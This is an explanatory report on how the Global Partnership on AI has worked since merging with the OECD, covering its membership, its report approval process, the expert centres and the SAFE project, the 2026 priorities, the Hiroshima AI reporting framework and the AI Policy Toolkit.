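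GPAI is larger than WAICO, and its members include the United States, India, Japan and most of the EU. But it added only two countries in the 19 months after the merger, while WAICO started with 29. The comparison is a little unfair to GPAI, because founders can all sign on the same day, whereas GPAI considers applicants individually.

The terms of entry probably explain some of the difference in reach. A country applying to GPAI must adhere to a text that OECD countries wrote, provide information about its record and get the consent of all 47 members. WAICO's founders agreed to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, which nearly every country has already accepted. That is an easier commitment for a government that doesn't want to adopt OECD standards, though it gives less guidance on how the government should use AI.

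Countries may be able to belong to both GPAI and WAICO. GPAI's published conditions do not bar members from joining WAICO or WAICO members from applying to GPAI.

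## How the work and its priorities changed: from the Montreal and Paris centres to the OECD programme

Before the merger, the Montreal and Paris centres helped GPAI's experts run projects on its four original themes. The Montreal centre offered a professional team to structure, finance and manage applied AI projects, according to CEIMIA's *Rapport d'activité 2023-24* (2025).

In Scaling Responsible AI Solutions, a project under Montreal's old theme of responsible AI, expert mentors help AI teams put responsible-AI guidelines into practice. The project called for a third international group of teams and mentors in 2025, according to the OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*.

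The Paris centre runs AI@Work Labs, a network of research labs that study how people use AI in real workplaces. It began in February 2024, a few months before the merger, with five labs in France, the United Kingdom, Canada, Brazil and Poland. In *AI@Work Labs*, Kumar (2026) argues that research on AI and jobs relies heavily on large-scale statistics and seldom captures the experience of employees outside management. The network hopes to fill that gap with case studies. So far it has produced a literature review and a survey of its own labs, which found a shared interest in job quality, skills and AI governance. Joint research was due to start in 2026.

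### How a report gets GPAI's name

A GPAI report now starts with OECD staff. GPAI set out the steps in its concept note:

1. The secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts, in line with the work programme.
2. The Steering Group comments on the outline.
3. The Plenary comments on the outline, which the secretariat may have revised by then.
4. The secretariat writes the full report in consultation with the experts.
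5. The Plenary asks for changes, or approves the report and "declassifies" it (the OECD's term for clearing a document for publication).
6. The report appears on GPAI's webpage with the GPAI and OECD logos.

Governments see each report at least twice before publication, or three times if they are on the Steering Group. Before this, GPAI's experts published on their own responsibility.

Several of GPAI's current priorities are databases, which go through a lighter process. The secretariat proposes a database, the Steering Group and the Plenary comment on it, and it goes live. The concept note does not list a separate approval step.

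Experts and centres can also work outside the programme, under an affiliated brand with its own logo. They inform members through the secretariat, and members have three weeks to comment on the proposal and the use of the brand. The concept note has no rule for handling a member's objection. The partnership's budget does not fund these projects, so the centres rely on their own governments and any partners they can find.

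Affiliated projects now use the brand "GPAI Associated Project", and AI@Work Labs is one of them. Kumar's report opens with a notice that it "was not subject to approval by GPAI and OECD members".

The centres therefore lost much of their influence over work published under the GPAI name alone. In return, each has a seat on the Steering Group, where it can propose projects, and observer status in the Plenary. The OECD (2024) promised at the time of the merger that the centres would "continue to take an active role". They have, but much of their activity is in projects that GPAI neither funds nor formally endorses.

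In practice, the two routes are less separate than the concept note suggests. NICT reported that the secretariat's proposals to the Plenary for 2026 included the centres' planned projects, and the OECD now lists the associated projects under GPAI's 2026 work plan. This probably makes the centres' work more visible to governments, and it also gives them an earlier chance to discourage a project they dislike.

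### A safety project between the two systems

The Tokyo centre's first project, Safety and Assurance of Generative AI (SAFE), began before the OECD–GPAI partnership and finished after it was formed. GPAI included SAFE in its 2024 work plan after G7 governments called for practical projects on the subject. The project was meant to map organisations working on AI safety, assess their methods and then offer solutions to GPAI's members.

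After the merger, SAFE became a project directly under the OECD, according to NICT's *SAFE Project*. The Tokyo centre invited about 400 GPAI and OECD experts to apply and selected 18. They worked on the technical safety of large language models, the data behind those models, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of task. They held their first full meeting in October 2024, followed by seven working-group meetings, and the work ended that December.

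Publication took longer than the research. According to NICT, the reports were going through the OECD's and GPAI's approval processes from April 2025. The main report was published on 2 September, according to the OECD's *GPAI SAFE project report* (2025).

It is unclear who gave the report final approval. *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models* (Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues, 2025) says that the SAFE project itself agreed to declassify the report, although the concept note gives that power to the Plenary. The OECD published the report with a disclaimer that the opinions were the authors' own. Members may have allowed a leftover project to finish under something like the old rules.

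The AGI group produced a searchable database of risks and possible remedies. Its successor, Global Risk and AI Safety Preparedness (GRASP), is based at the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai, outside GPAI's membership. The school has offered the database to GPAI and hopes to add it to the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, according to an article on the OECD's AI website.

### The experts after the merger

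The OECD says it and GPAI combined their experts into one community of more than 500 people from government, business, universities and civil society. The OECD's page on the centres gives a lower figure, "240+ experts", but this may be old, since the page also has an outdated count of 44 member countries. By either figure, the community is much larger than GPAI's old experts group.

Members can nominate experts at any time, and the concept note sets no fixed terms. The secretariat also invites experts, with the aim of improving the balance of regions, subjects and gender.

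The experts join working groups linked to the work programme. At the merger there were ten groups. Four came from GPAI, one for each old theme, and six from the OECD:

- AI, data and privacy
- an index of countries' progress on AI
- risk and accountability
- the future of AI
- AI incidents
- computing and climate

The secretariat was supposed to look for gaps and duplication among the GPAI and OECD groups. In November 2026 the OECD's AI website still had pages for all four old GPAI groups alongside those for the OECD's own. For example, it listed "Data Governance" separately from "AI, Data & Privacy". The website may be out of date, but there is little public evidence of a thorough reorganisation.

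The rules give reason to worry that the experts have lost independence, though nobody seems to have made this criticism at length in public since the merger. Governments can block the experts' conclusions from appearing under GPAI's name, and OECD staff write the reports. Staff may also influence who leads the experts. Under the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024), which covered the OECD's own network at the time of the merger, the secretariat nominated each group's co-chairs and consulted member countries on the choice. If that practice continued, the secretariat also helps choose some members of the Steering Group, because the co-chairs sit on it.

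The best reply is in Wyckoff's Brookings essay. He wrote that outside experts at the OECD take part in discussions, can read most documents and can speak directly to governments. He thought that experts, who are busy, needed to know what effect their work would have.

His reply is persuasive about influence but doesn't settle the question of independence. Experts can still publish what they like through the centres, so they lose only GPAI's name and the attention it brings. That loss would matter most if a finding embarrassed a member government. No government is publicly known to have blocked a report, though a blocked report would probably stay private.

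### What the centres do now

The centres organise their work as a cycle. They hold innovation workshops where experts and governments define a problem. They then test ideas in a "lab", develop promising ones in an "incubator", and teach the results through an "academy". The centres are supporting nine associated projects in 2026.

Two of these concern data. One helps public institutions share data safely, with workshops for GPAI members planned for 2026. The other looks for ways to persuade data holders to share data for AI training. Two more grew out of a workshop in Tokyo in May 2025, which more than 170 people from 40 countries attended, according to CEIMIA. One aims to build datasets and models for a wider range of languages and cultures. The other is an online platform where countries can share AI practices they have tested.

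GPAI's future-of-work group started the student project in 2021, and all three centres now take part. Montreal runs SimuvAction, Paris runs the AI Grand Challenge, and Tokyo organises field research by students. According to LIRAES, a research laboratory at Université Paris Cité, the organisers of the 2026 Grand Challenge planned to present its results at VivaTech, a Paris technology fair, and to share a final report with the OECD.

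The heads of the centres have not changed since they reported to ministers in Belgrade in December 2024. NICT reported that Yuko Harayama still led the Tokyo centre in June 2026, and Sophie Fallaha was still executive director in Montreal that month, according to CEIMIA (2026). Aurélie Simard was director in Paris in February 2026, according to a conference programme from Arborus (2026).

Each centre still depends on its own country for money, so a change of priorities by the Canadian, French or Japanese government could end a centre's projects without any decision by GPAI. The OECD confirms the national funding but gives no amounts. When Canada announced a new AI strategy in June 2026, CEIMIA welcomed it and offered to help carry it out, but did not mention any new money for the centre in its statement.

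### Old themes and new priorities

The priorities ministers highlighted in New Delhi in February 2026 look quite different from the four original themes. The table lists the priorities from the co-chairs' summary (GPAI) and shows where each one originated.

| Priority in 2026 | Planned work | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Policy tracking | Expand the OECD.AI Policy Navigator, a database of AI policies | Existing OECD work |
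| Computing and investment | Publish new live data on both | Addition to the OECD's databases |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Make it easier to use and attract more participants | G7 request to the OECD in 2024 |
| Agentic AI | Continue studying AI systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy | New GPAI project, with the Tokyo centre |
| Tools catalogue | Add open-source tools for trustworthy AI | Existing OECD work |
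| AI Policy Toolkit | Help governments choose and design policies | OECD ministerial meeting in 2025 |
| Agriculture | Study how AI is changing farming and other sectors | Already on the agenda for the planned 2025 summit in Bratislava |

Agentic AI is the clearest example of new GPAI work. The Policy Navigator and the catalogue are OECD products that now count towards GPAI's programme. The reporting framework and the Toolkit are harder to classify because they appeared after the merger, but the requests for them went to the OECD, and GPAI has mainly supported and promoted them.

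None of the four old themes appears by name in the ministers' list. They are easier to recognise in the centres' associated projects, which include mentoring for responsible AI, data sharing and research on work. So GPAI's original subjects have largely moved to projects that its own budget doesn't fund. The shift towards databases and policy guidance is clear, although the ministers' list was not exhaustive and the OECD has its own research on AI and jobs.

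This work may be more useful to governments than many of the expert projects were. A ministry writing an AI strategy can look up what other countries have done in the Policy Navigator, and the OECD plans a simpler form for national contacts to add their countries' policies. The OECD also opened the catalogue further in February 2026, when it invited developers anywhere in the world to submit open-source tools.

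### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The Hiroshima AI Process began during Japan's G7 presidency in 2023 and produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, such as assessing risks, reporting incidents and protecting information. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether organisations followed the code, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. This time the G7 gave the task to the OECD rather than GPAI.

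The OECD responded with a public questionnaire, which it launched in February 2025. The questionnaire has seven themes, including how organisations identify and manage risks, handle security and incidents, and label AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers so that others can compare them, and it published 25 reports in 2025.

Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The first version suited large model developers best. The new one separates organisations that build models from those that build applications or use other companies' systems, so each can focus on the relevant questions. It also has more tick-box answers, a link to the tools catalogue and questions about AI agents.

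More than 50 organisations pledged to use it, according to the OECD (2026). They included Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Fayston Preparatory School and RATP, the Paris transport operator. Google, Anthropic and Meta were not on the list, though organisations can file a report without pledging.

The OECD had received 31 reports by the end of September, according to its *Inside AI risk management*, so at most about three-fifths of those who pledged had filed. It had asked for reports by 1 September for its next analysis but will now accept them until 15 January 2027, which may help bring in the missing reports.

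*Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) reports early results on AI agents from 31 organisations. Of these, 26 build or use agents, and 20 of those 26 have specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight assess the whole system, including the model and the tools and data an agent can reach. That is low, given that an agent's access to other systems determines much of the damage it could do.

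These figures come from organisations that volunteered and described their own practices, so they probably look better than figures for the whole industry would. The framework makes companies' claims easier to check, but a published answer does not prove that a company does what it describes.

Companies in Europe have a practical reason to take part. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French organisation, compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and the related code of practice. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, it found that 80% of the questions covered subjects that are also in the EU rules, and that 58% of those, or about 46% of all the questions, matched the rules strongly or partly. A company can therefore reuse some of its EU paperwork, but would still have to write a good part of the report from scratch.

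### The AI Policy Toolkit

The OECD released the first version of the AI Policy Toolkit in June 2026, a year after its ministerial meeting started the project. The Toolkit is a website for officials who accept the OECD AI Principles but don't know how to turn them into policy. They can complete a survey to find gaps in their country's policies, or search for examples from elsewhere. The Toolkit covers six areas of AI policy and does not score or rank countries, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*, which still describes it as a beta version.

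OECD staff designed it with future users at four workshops in Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa. Officials in Bangkok wanted help deciding what to do first and in what order, as well as finding gaps, according to the OECD's *From dialogue to delivery*. Japan and the United Kingdom supported the work in Southeast Asia, and other funders and supporters included France, Italy, Korea, the EU and the Inter-American Development Bank.

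The Toolkit also puts GPAI in contact with countries outside its membership. Singapore is GPAI's only member in Southeast Asia, but officials from across the region attended a workshop in March 2026. The Tokyo centre introduced GPAI to the officials and invited them to future activities, according to NICT (2026).

There appear to be no public figures yet on how many governments use the Toolkit. An article published by the OECD when the Toolkit was released proposed a better measure: within a year, there should be concrete cases in which it helped a country turn a principle into practice.

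### AI agents and assurance

GPAI's project on agentic AI combines work by the secretariat and the Tokyo centre, which interviewed companies and other organisations in several countries about how they use agents. At a workshop in November 2025, experts asked for coverage of more regions and subjects, and Harayama presented the results to the Plenary in June 2026. The OECD has since published a report on agents, based on interviews with practitioners, that seems to come from this work.

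This gives a centre more influence than an associated project does, because the secretariat can use the centre's research in a report for governments. But the Tokyo centre gives up some control, since it shares responsibility for the project with the secretariat.

GPAI is also returning to the subject of SAFE. Its expert workshop on 8 December 2026 is about AI assurance, the testing, certifying and monitoring of AI systems to show that they are safe and work as intended. The OECD has scheduled 90 minutes for it, with Rendtorff-Smith as moderator. The five speakers come from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, the engineering association IEEE, the non-profit SaferAI, the standards body ISO and Korea's AI safety institute. None represents the Montreal, Paris or Tokyo centre, though the centres' staff can attend as members of the expert community.
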